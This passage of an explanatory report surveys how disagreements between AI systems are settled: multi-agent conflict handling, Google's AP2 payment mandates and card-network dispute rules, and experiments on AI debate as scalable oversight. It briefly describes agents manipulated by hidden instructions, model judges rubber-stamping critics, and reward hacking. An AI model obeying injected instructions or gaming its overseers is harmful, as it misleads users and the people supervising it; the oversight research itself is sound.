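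The same rules would accept the skull answer whether or not the two explanations counted as similar. They probably would, since they differ mainly in the words "right" and "left", but even if they did not, the agents' matching conclusions would be enough. Different reasons strengthen a conclusion when they are compatible, as with the advertising and the partnerships, but when they contradict each other, at least one is false. A measure of similarity does not distinguish compatible reasons from contradictory ones, so the system has to check whether the claims can all be true.

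### Disputes over facts, plans and values

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) argues that different disagreements need different responses. Uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may require negotiation. The information in the last column below follows from this distinction and the cases above.

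| Dispute over | Example | Response | What the arbitrator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Which way the sphenoid rotated | Inquiry | The original evidence, the exact claims that conflict, and a test or reference that could settle them |
| Plans | How to launch on the smaller budget | Deliberation | The options, the constraints each must meet, their expected effects, and what can be undone |
| Values | Whether protection from abuse outweighs free expression | Negotiation, or a decision by someone with the authority to make it | Who is affected, which priorities each option favours, and how the result changes with the weights |

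Sending users the wrong information can make a dispute look solvable when it is not. More evidence about a comment's likely effects will not settle how much offence a moderator should tolerate for the sake of free expression. In the skull case, by contrast, it would be useless to ask a doctor which agent's priorities they prefer.

It isn't always obvious which kind of dispute has arisen. One comment in the moderation study accused "these people" of destroying everything "we built". Agents focused on harm and community norms wanted to remove it, while those focused on free expression and the law wanted to keep it. Wawer and Chudziak note that nobody knew whom the comment was about. A moderator should find that out first, because the answer might end the disagreement, even though it looks like a conflict of values.

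Mirsky and colleagues also warn that combining several people's positions into one recommendation can hide whose priorities prevailed. A merged answer to a factual dispute may at least be correct, but merging positions in a dispute about values is itself a decision, and the user may approve it without knowing that anyone made it.

### Two reports or one

Microsoft sells both designs in Researcher, a research agent in its Copilot software. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on the company's blog, describes a default mode called Critique, in which one model drafts a report, another reviews and improves it, and the user receives a single text. In the alternative mode, Council, models from Anthropic and OpenAI each write a full report, and a third model summarizes where the reports agree and differ. According to the post, Critique scored 7 points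 higher than the best previously published system on a benchmark of 100 research tasks. The post gives no results on whether people who use Council make better decisions.

A merged report is quicker to read, and the benchmark suggests it can also be better. But if the reviewing model removes a claim, the user has no second report in which to see the disagreement. Side-by-side reports preserve the disagreement, although the reader may have to find one contradictory sentence in two long documents. A summary of differences helps only if the model writing it detects the contradiction, and the combining agent in the lymph-node case did not.

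Experiments give little reason to think that people use separate outputs well. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. All of them saw an AI's overall recommendation, and half also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. Seeing the separate assessments made people more likely to follow correct advice (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) but less likely to override wrong advice (35.8%, down from 41.9%). People found visible agreement persuasive, even though the researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its assessments agreed. Visible disagreement did not change their decisions.

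That experiment may understate how useful side-by-side display is, because agreement often carries some information in real use and participants always had an overall verdict to fall back on. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) comes closer to testing a choice between two positions. People saw a model's two candidate answers to questions on which its confidence was low. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

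Showing users a dissenting view can still reduce the pressure to agree. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers on tasks such as predicting a person's income. Strong consensus led people to rely on the advice too much. A single dissenter weakened this effect, but wide disagreement confused people. Small panels improved accuracy over a single adviser, and larger panels did not improve it further.

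The most promising display may therefore fall between two complete reports and one merged answer. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate outputs only when they conflict, explaining the conflict, and stating what it means for the system's reliability. For the skull, the user would see one sentence on the disputed direction of rotation, with a link to each agent's argument. In an AI debate before a human judge, by contrast, the agents disagree by design.

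### Letting an arbiter agent decide first

Another approach is to have software handle most conflicts and send only the remainder to a person. Amazon Web Services recommends this in *AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems*. The arbiter agent stays inactive until a specialised agent requests arbitration. It then applies stored policies: priorities for competing claims on a resource, confidence scores for conflicting decisions, and rollback instructions when an action breaks a constraint. If the arbiter cannot resolve a conflict, it sends a notification or opens a ticket for a person.

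This suits disputes over resources, where consistency matters and people would be too slow to decide every case. It also keeps trivial conflicts from overwhelming the operator. But confidence scores are a poor way to settle a factual dispute unless the agents' confidence reliably tracks their accuracy, and they cannot settle a dispute over values. BoardroomAI forbids its moderator from resolving such conflicts by averaging confidence.

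AWS does not define when a conflict is unresolvable. If the policy is to side with the more confident agent, it would resolve nearly every conflict, and hardly any would reach a person. The arbiter would not help with the skull either, because no agent noticed the conflict and so none would have requested arbitration.

The guidance recommends monitoring how often conflicts occur, how often they reach a person, and which pairs of agents are involved. Reviewers can use these figures to spot a badly designed system, but not to tell whether the arbiter chose the right side. Someone would have to check that by reviewing a sample of the conflicts it settled, with both original positions on record, and a sample of the cases where the agents appeared to agree.

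## Purchases made by AI agents: evidence for a payment dispute

A company that runs all the agents in a decision tool can read all their logs. But when a customer's shopping agent buys from a shop's sales agent, the agents have different owners, and neither owner has much reason to trust the other's log. Whoever settles a dispute between them needs records that neither side could have changed afterwards.

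Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which it announced in September 2025, to produce such records. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body for authentication standards, announced in April that it would use AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework to develop standards for agent purchases.

A sale between two AI agents goes through only if both accept it, so a dispute starts later, when the user sees the purchase and complains to the bank that issued their card. The arbitrator therefore decides between the agents' owners rather than between the agents, using evidence that the owners' software produced.

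### What each party signs

AP2 relies on digital signatures. A signature shows which key signed a document and whether the document has changed since. AP2 also uses hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if any part of the document changes. One record can include the hash of another, which links the two.

The current specification, version 0.2 of AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, defines two kinds of signed authorisation, called mandates. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. An open mandate of either kind sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, and a closed one authorises a specific purchase.

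Suppose a user asks an agent to buy running shoes for up to 120 dollars and does not want to be asked again. The purchase could go like this:

1. The agent finds three suitable models at two shops, all of them still too expensive, and drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists the three models in the user's size, a quantity of one and the two shops. The payment mandate sets a maximum of 120 dollars, names the same shops and includes the hash of the checkout mandate.
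2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen controlled by ordinary software and not by a language model, shows both drafts to the user. The user approves them, for example with a face scan, and the surface signs them. Both mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them.
3. A week later, one pair drops to 118 dollars in a clearance sale that excludes returns. The shop signs a checkout with the product, the price and its terms.
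4. The agent signs two closed mandates. Each includes the hash of the shop's checkout and the hash of the corresponding open mandate.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against the user's limits and releases a payment token. The shop checks that the pair is on the user's list.
6. The shop's payment processor checks the payment mandate and takes the money. The processor signs a receipt for the payment, and the shop signs one for the order.

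Ordinary code must carry out all these checks, even if the shop uses an AI agent to talk to customers. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent attackers from manipulating an agent with hidden instructions, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. The mandates limit the damage a manipulated shopping agent can do. It might choose the worst of the three pairs, but the checks should stop it from buying a television.

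Under one of AP2's two trust models, the company that provides the agent obtains the user's consent and signs in step 2 with its own key instead of the user's. The same company may also run the trusted surface and the wallet. If the user later denies approving anything, the main evidence against them comes from the company whose agent made the purchase. AP2 requires that company to prevent the agent from accessing the key, but the arbitrator has to rely on the company's word that the user saw the screen.

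### Who can inspect the records

| Record | Who signs it | What it establishes | Who may be able to supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | The user, or the agent's provider | Which products and shops the user allowed | Shopping agent, shop |
| Open payment mandate | The user, or the agent's provider | The spending limit and who could receive the money | Shopping agent, credential provider, card network, payment processor |
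| Shop's checkout, inside the closed checkout mandate | The shop | The product, price and terms on offer | Shopping agent, shop |
| Closed mandates | The agent, or the user if present | Acceptance of this purchase and this payment | The same parties as for the open mandates |
| Receipts | The shop and the payment processor | Whether each accepted the mandate it received | The same parties as for the mandates |

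AP2 splits the records to protect the user's privacy. The shop does not need to see the 120-dollar limit, and the payment companies do not need the list of shoes. As a result, the bank handling the complaint may start with only half of the evidence. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), which covers a banking conference in November, likewise reports that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

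Even the shop's copy of the checkout mandate is incomplete. The agent must reveal only the conditions the shop needs, so it would show that the purchased pair was on the list and hide the other two. An arbitrator with only the shop's copy could not tell whether the agent passed over a pair that the user could have returned.

To verify the evidence, the arbitrator recomputes the hash of the shop's checkout, confirms that both mandates refer to it, and matches each receipt to its mandate. If the shop had added the "no returns" condition after the sale, the hashes would no longer match. However, AP2 does not specify how an arbitrator obtains the records or uses them in a decision, or how long anyone must keep them. It states that an automated way to retrieve the checkout mandate would be very useful, but leaves this to later work.

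### Which questions the signatures settle

In the shoe example, the signatures settle most factual questions. The user, or a provider acting for them, authorised this agent to buy one of three models from either of two shops. The agent bought a listed model from a permitted shop and paid two dollars less than the limit. The shop told the agent that it would not accept returns. The receipts must include the time they were created, but timestamps in the mandates are optional.

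Even a price check works only if everyone reads the number the same way. AP2 stores the limit in whole cents, so 120 dollars is stored as 12000. But one example in its documentation gives a maximum of 100.50, which a program following that rule would read as about one dollar.

The signatures don't show whether the user would have accepted shoes they couldn't return. The user never saw the final checkout, and the open mandate had no condition about returns. AP2's standard conditions for a checkout cover only the shops and the products.

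The first version of AP2 let a mandate require that a purchase be refundable, as a sample mandate for "some cool red shoes in my size" did. The mandate also kept the request in plain language, and the user signed it. Version 0.2 instead uses product lists, which a shop's software can check. No program can reliably check whether shoes are cool. But an arbitrator no longer receives the sentence closest to what the user meant. The agent turns the user's request into a list of conditions before anyone signs, and AP2 leaves the details of that step outside its scope.

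Each side has a reasonable case. The user can argue that people who buy shoes without trying them on expect to be able to return them, and that the agent should have asked. The shop can reply that it stated its terms, sold a product on the list and had no access to the conversation. The agent's provider can point out that the user approved a set of conditions that included nothing about returns.

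To choose between these arguments, an arbitrator would want the original conversation and the screen on which the user approved the mandates. If the agent proposed the three models from pages that promised 30-day returns, the user's case is much stronger. A log of the agent's reasons at the time of purchase would also help, more than an explanation generated after the complaint. AP2 requires none of this and treats the user's prompts as private. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter article from an AI company, identifies the same missing evidence: the original request, the agent's interpretation of it, and the reason for its choice.

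AP2's first version included a table of common disputes and the evidence for each. In one, the agent picks the wrong item and the user approves the final cart. In another, the agent buys something that violates the user's signed instructions. The purchase of the non-returnable shoes fits neither case, because the user did not approve the cart and the agent did not break a condition.

*ADRP* (Stone, 2026), an internet draft from September, rejects the assumption that a valid set of cryptographic proofs means the seller has fulfilled the contract. It distinguishes disputes that software can settle using the signed records from those that need judgment, which may go to a human or an AI model. A dispute over the 120-dollar limit belongs in the first group, and one over the return policy belongs in the second.

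AP2's receipts show that the shop accepted the order and that the processor handled the payment, but not that a parcel arrived or that it contained the right shoes, so the arbitrator would also need delivery records and perhaps photographs.

### Asking the user before the purchase

The simplest solution would have been to ask the user about returns before paying, which AP2 allows. A developer can define a new condition, such as "returnable within 30 days", and a shop whose software does not recognise it must treat it as unmet. The shop can then send back an error that brings the user in to approve the final checkout. The error does not have to include an explanation, though a separate draft standard for signed escalation requests specifies what such a message must contain.

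A shop can also bring the user back in whenever it is unsure what they want. Here it had little reason to, since the pair was on the list and an extra question might have lost the sale. In the first version of AP2, merchants were expected to weigh completed sales against returns and dissatisfied customers when deciding whether to ask. The decision to consult the user therefore rests partly with the shop, which has a financial interest in completing the sale without asking.

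Users who are asked to approve a purchase may do so without checking it. Their signature on the final checkout proves that they approved the cart, but it is the same whether or not they read the terms. A user who rubber-stamps a purchase can therefore lose a later dispute over it.

The approval can be narrow. Users of ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa and which launched in November, approve each purchase with a biometric check. This approval covers the merchant, items, amount and delivery details, according to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, which helps merchants contest card disputes. The guide's list does not include return terms.

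### What Visa and Mastercard require

When a cardholder disputes a purchase, the bank can reverse the payment through a chargeback, which takes the money back from the merchant. The card networks' rules determine the permitted grounds for a chargeback and who bears the loss. Visa added rules for agent purchases in April 2026, on the 18th according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Mastercard has mostly relied on separate programmes. The table draws on Chargeflow's account of Visa's October rulebook and on *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, a May analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons.

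| | Visa | Mastercard |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent rules are | A dedicated section of the public rulebook | Programmes such as Agent Pay; the public processing rules do not mention agents |
| Evidence before the purchase | The cardholder's consent, identity checks, and instructions with an expiry date | A record of what the buyer intended to buy |
| Evidence of the agent's identity | A registered provider and a token issued for the agent's use | A token tied to a registered agent |
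| Evidence after the purchase | An order confirmation, available for at least 120 days | No agent-specific requirement in the public processing rules |
| Responsibility for the agent's actions | The cardholder, as if they had made the payment | No agent-specific rule in the public processing rules |

Mastercard's record of intent, called Verifiable Intent, may come to resemble AP2's mandates. The FIDO Alliance says that Mastercard developed it with Google and that it is compatible with AP2.

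Visa's rules are clearer, but they don't settle who pays when an agent exceeds the cardholder's spending limit. One rule requires the agent to buy only within the cardholder's criteria, and another makes the cardholder responsible for any action by a registered agent provider. An agent that spends $150 when the limit is $120 breaks the first rule, but the second appears to make the cardholder responsible for the charge. Chargeflow notes that Visa does not explain how a bank should weigh this responsibility in a dispute.

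Neither Mastercard nor Visa has a dispute category for purchases in which an agent misunderstood its instructions. TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* found none in Mastercard's public chargeback guide of May 2026, and Visa handles agent purchases through its ordinary dispute process. The user must therefore choose between claims designed for human buyers.

The user could claim that the payment was unauthorised. Where a verified agent paid with a network token, the issuing bank typically bears the loss from fraud. But the user did authorise the agent. FBT Gibbons concludes that if an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price, the purchase may still count as authorised under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments. Chargeflow makes a similar argument about Regulation Z, which covers credit cards. US regulators have not applied either regulation's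 definition of an unauthorised payment to AI agents. In Britain, the Treasury closed a consultation on agentic payments on 6 October and had published no response by mid-November, according to Chargeflow.

The user could instead claim that the goods were not as described. TinyFish expects buyers who dislike an agent's choice to make this claim because it is the closest available dispute category. The merchant then loses unless it can show that the order matched both the user's mandate and the product listing. The shop that sold the shoes can show both, so it would probably win, and the user would be stuck with shoes they can't return.

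The outcome might differ with American Express, which in April announced protection for eligible cardholders who are charged because of a registered agent's mistake. But someone would still have to decide whether choosing non-returnable shoes was a mistake.

None of these rules makes the agent's provider pay, although its software chose the shoes. Even an arbitrator who blames the provider can assign the loss only to the user, the shop or a bank. Contracts can move the cost to the provider afterwards, but TinyFish notes that small merchants rarely have the bargaining power to demand such terms.

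The payment method matters even more. AP2 also works with x402, a protocol for paying in stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency). FBT Gibbons points out that x402 has no chargebacks. A user who paid this way could have a complete set of signed records but no card network or bank to reverse the payment.

Visa has acknowledged that the system is unfinished. In a paper on its payment priorities, Visa calls for new models for signed evidence of intent and for liability when no human is present.

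### Who makes the first decision

The bank that issued the card is the first to decide whether to credit the cardholder and which dispute category applies. The category determines what evidence the merchant needs. If the bank treats the shoe complaint as fraud, the outcome depends on the agent's identity and token. If the bank treats it as a complaint about the goods, the listing and the return policy matter more.

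It is unclear whether a person or a program makes this decision. AP2's documentation refers only to a "network adjudicator", such as a card network, that compares the mandate with the complaint. Neither FBT Gibbons nor Chargeflow cites a rule that requires a human at this stage.

In *When AI Agents Get It Wrong, Who Takes the Call?*, Griefer (2026), the president of the payments company Maverick, argues that agents should gather the evidence and match the records in a chargeback, but that a person should sign off the final ruling in disputed high-value cases. This is an executive's opinion, and a 118-dollar pair of shoes would be unlikely to count as high-value. Even in larger cases, a person who signs off a ruling using a file compiled by an agent is closer to a reviewer than an arbitrator. If the file contained the payment mandate but not the shop's terms, the reviewer could not tell from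 it that the dispute was about returns.

There seem to be no published figures on how often people dispute purchases made by AI agents, who wins, or how often a human reverses the first decision, although Visa (2026) announced in July that agents were already buying from participating merchants across Europe. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports a warning that the industry has largely neglected what happens after such a sale, but the company giving the warning sells dispute services.

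The figures in circulation don't measure disputes over purchases made by AI agents. Mastercard and the research firm Datos Insights forecast in June that chargebacks would cost 36.9 billion dollars worldwide in 2026, but this covers all card purchases. Chargeflow calculates that a shop's dispute rate would rise from 0.6% to 1.14% if agents placed a tenth of its orders and customers disputed 6% of those, but it says it invented these inputs. Real figures will be hard to collect as long as agent purchases have the same dispute codes as all other purchases, and Chargeflow advises merchants to label agent orders themselves.

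## AI debate: people judging two opposing systems

The disputes described so far arose by accident, and the person had to settle them using whatever the systems had recorded. In AI debate, researchers instead have two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than the models decides which answer is right. The aim is to let people supervise models that know more than they do. Someone who could not check a long answer alone may be able to once an opposing model points out its weakest step.

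A debate judge does nearly the same job as an arbitrator, but the experiments simplify it. The debaters are usually copies of one model, so they argue about equally well. Researchers normally tell one debater to defend the right answer and the other to defend a wrong one. In a real dispute, both systems can be wrong, and the system that argues better may be the mistaken one.

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer. The judge can often question the model, but nobody argues the other side. In most of these experiments, the model has to defend the wrong answer half of the time. The judge's role in consultancy is close to a reviewer's, so the comparison shows what a second, opposing system adds.

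### Early experiments and checked quotations

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They reasoned that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, so a model rewarded for winning should do best by being honest. In their experiments, debaters revealed information that helped a limited judge classify images more accurately.

Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers*, had models debate questions about long stories. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge could see only short quotations from it, which software had checked against the text. Human judges answered up to 88% of the questions correctly, and judges did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

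A checked quotation proves that the words are in the story, but not that they mean what the debater says they mean. A debater could quote a character who is lying, or stop just before a sentence that reverses the meaning. In a debate, the opponent can quote the next sentence, but a consultancy has no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when people played the consultant, judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

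Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage in these reading tasks shrinks once the judge can see the story. Some of the benefit therefore came from debaters finding the relevant passage. That is still useful to an arbitrator with a thousand-line log, but it is more a form of search than a test of reasoning.

People also seldom have firm views about a story they have not read. Michael and colleagues acknowledged in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that their judges began with no strong opinion, so the experiment could not show how debate works on people who have one. An arbitrator often has an opinion beforehand, if only about which of the two systems is more reliable.

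### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people with strong beliefs about COVID-19. They chose 121 claims from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. They selected 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half of the judges held mainstream beliefs about the pandemic, and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus.

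Each judge first decided whether a claim was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In a debate, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued for and against the claim over three rounds, citing sources the researchers had supplied. The judge could question either debater in each round. In a consultancy, one copy of GPT-4o argued for a randomly chosen position, also over three rounds with questions. The judge then gave a final answer, a new confidence rating and a written reason. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and sessions lasted about 11 minutes.

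| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Its lead over consultancy was much larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7), but only because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptics better. The paper describes the lead among sceptics as not statistically significant in its text (p = 0.2) but as significant in a figure caption. The two groups started out almost equally accurate, so a person's general view of the pandemic poorly predicted how well they would judge a specific claim.

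The consultancy sessions show how strongly a single advocate can influence people. The table gives the share of judges whose final answer was correct.

| | Consultant argued for the right answer | Consultant argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge was right at first | 89.6% | 49.3% |
| Judge was wrong at first | 74.7% | 18.9% |

When a consultant argued against a judge whose answer was correct, the judge abandoned that answer about half the time. Only 39.5% of mainstream judges kept the correct answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptics.

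Overall, judges' final answers were right in 84% of the sessions where the consultant was right and in 37% of those where it was wrong. If judges reacted the same way to a consultant that was right 70% of the time, they would be right about 70% of the time, the same as after debate. With a more accurate consultant, they would do better than after debate. Debate's advantage therefore depends heavily on the consultant being made wrong half of the time.

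Judges also had a more realistic sense of how sure they should be after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. A perfect judge scores 0, and someone who always states 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they would have scored better by always saying 50%. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0 points with a consultant and by 9.9 with debaters. Judges were overconfident under both methods, mostly when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

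Debate seems to have helped mainly by keeping judges who were already right from changing their answers. Among judges who began at least 70% confident, 13.1% of those who were right switched to the wrong answer after debate, compared with 26.7% after hearing from a single consultant. The consultant may have been more effective for confident judges who were wrong, correcting 41.9% of them compared with 33.3% for debate, but this difference was not significant. A judge who firmly believes the wrong system may still believe it after hearing both sides.

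Debate's advantage may also be smaller on other subjects. The NeurIPS abstract of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds sessions with human judges on climate change and reports that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

### Unfamiliar subjects and several judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used debate topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They analysed decisions by 507 people, who each judged one case. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each of which had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers instructed the debaters to keep to a consistent position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have moved towards agreement.

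Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate but did not change significantly after consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). The finding supports debate, but the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be a return to the average. Its final accuracy was also less than eight points above chance, which is too low for settling important disputes.

Accuracy after debate improved when Carro and colleagues combined independent answers from several people. It was 62.5% with a majority vote and 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Letting the judges discuss the case after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. If a dispute is important enough for several arbitrators, it therefore seems better to collect their answers separately.

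Judges were also right more often when they were confident. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with 75.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 85. These judges were still overconfident, as in the COVID-19 study. Even so, an organisation could accept confident rulings and send the others to a second person, although only 27.6% of the judgements reached that level.

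Results from model judges did not match those from people. After debate, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o judges with human-like profiles reached 78.5% and beat the human judges. Experiments with model judges can suggest how a debate might go wrong, but designers can't use them to predict how accurate people will be.

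### When the single adviser is usually right

In both human experiments, the consultant was wrong about half the time, and a company would not keep using a system that was wrong that often. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, argue that researchers should compare new methods with open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it has chosen itself. They knew of no published test in which any method of this kind had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as consultant. The experiment by Carro and colleagues did not test this, because the consultant was assigned its answers instead of choosing them.

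Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers in Britain 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. The participants saw an answer from GPT-4 and knew that such answers were usually but not always right. They then had about 20 minutes to research each question online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, compared with 73% for participants with the list and 74% for those without it. Following GPT-4 every time would therefore have worked about as well and saved many hours. The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was larger when it was right. One participant found nothing "which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be correct. The list was of limited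 use. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the list's suggestions would point a non-expert towards the right answer.

These participants were reviewers who had time and full internet access, but no opponent to show them where to look. They treated the absence of a contradiction as confirmation.

Showing people an opposing argument may not make them more accurate than the model. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, and people who talked to it were right 69% of the time. People who also read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

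Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a well-known positive result from Bowman and colleagues (2022), *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, which found that people who talked to a model answered hard questions better than people or the model could alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. But in the transcripts of one task, a test of factual knowledge, participants who answered correctly sent an average of 4.52 messages, those who answered wrongly sent 5.60, and those who sent none did best, which suggests another explanation.

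People would see a similar gain if they simply answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives about 55 correct answers. The model gets 70 right, and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. If the person answers the 40 they know and copies the model on the other 60, they get 82 right. That beats both their own score and the model's, even though they haven't examined any of the model's answers and catch none of its errors on the 60 questions they don't know.

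The transcripts don't prove that people did this, because hard questions may take longer to discuss. In Bowman's other task, about stories too long to read in the time allowed, conversation length made no difference. But the example shows why a human-machine team's high score is weak evidence that the human checks anything.

These experiments did not test debate over several rounds, and Recchia and colleagues say their results reveal little about the promise of such methods in general. Recchia also co-wrote a separate study of the limits of debate, *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).

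### Checking a criticism or believing it

A judge who rules correctly after a debate may have checked the winning argument or believed it without checking. It is hard to tell which happened when the judge is a person, but a model judge writes out its reasoning, and researchers can read it. Elasky and colleagues read the reasoning of model judges in a study with no human participants. They used five pairs of models, with the stronger model in each pair arguing and the weaker one judging.

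The format also differed from a normal debate. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy, the critic, could agree or disagree with the solution. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. The baseline was an open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

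The researchers measured macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 scores for recognising correct solutions and for recognising wrong ones. They also read transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had done some checking of their own.

| Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic, in points | Judge checked, without a critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
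| Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic improved the first three judges' scores, mainly by helping them reject wrong solutions. For Qwen3.5-35B, the gain shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. The critic did not significantly help the last two judges, which checked less when they had a critic and summarised what it had written as if it were a witness statement. These critics were also no better than their judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the judges had little to gain from them.

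*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a case in which a critic helped the judge. The problem was to build a tree, a branching structure of connected points, in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals smaller than the number of points, *n*, but the lowest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs, which worked, and approved the program. When a critic supplied an input that would fail, three points with a total of three when the minimum is five, the judge worked this out for itself and rejected the program.

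In another case, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge produced a neat table of checks in which the program handled zero as a special case, but the program contained no such case. The judge dismissed the objection with high confidence, and anyone who skimmed its reasoning would have thought it was thorough.

Both objections were specific enough for a computer to test. If an escalation system ran the disputed input and showed the result, the arbitrator would not have to trust the critic or repeat the calculation. This would have settled both disputes, though it would not work for every dispute.

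Even the judges that checked may have relied on the critic more than the table suggests. The rates cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show what happened when a judge was misled. In the June 2026 update of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues report that the recall of one judge, Qwen3.5-35B (the share of cases of a given kind that it recognised), was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to err on harder problems, which would lower the judge's score anyway. But the researchers think much of the benefit comes from the critic's superior ability, and that the judge's contribution is "likely just rubber stamping".

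If so, the judge adds little to what the critic could do alone. An organisation may still accept this as long as the critic is more accurate than the proposer, but it should not count the judge as an independent safeguard. The same would apply to a person who always sided with the critic.

In comments on the post, Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study of debate, objected that this was not adversarial debate, because the critic was free to agree. Michael also suspected that macro-F1 favoured the debate format. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy had also risen, by 7.6 to 10.9 points for the three judges that benefited.

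Debate works less well when both sides can be wrong. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported experiments in which model debaters chose their own answers. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, because judges tended to endorse a plausible argument when neither answer was right. Showing judges only the answers worked at least as well as either method.

### What further rounds add

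Most of the critic's benefit came from its first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed all later replies, the three judges that benefited gave the same verdict as before in 94% to 99% of cases. Further speeches from a single advocate could make judgments worse. On maths problems, Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.641 when given only the proposed solution and 0.535 when also given the proposer's defence of it.

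A weaker judge may benefit from a longer debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton and colleagues limited a model judge to fewer than fifty words and switched off its step-by-step reasoning. This judge did better with an answer and a criticism than with the answer alone, and better still when the first model could reply. With a normal judge, the reply made no difference in preliminary tests. A human arbitrator with thirty seconds to decide might resemble the weakened judge, but would also have less time to read the reply.

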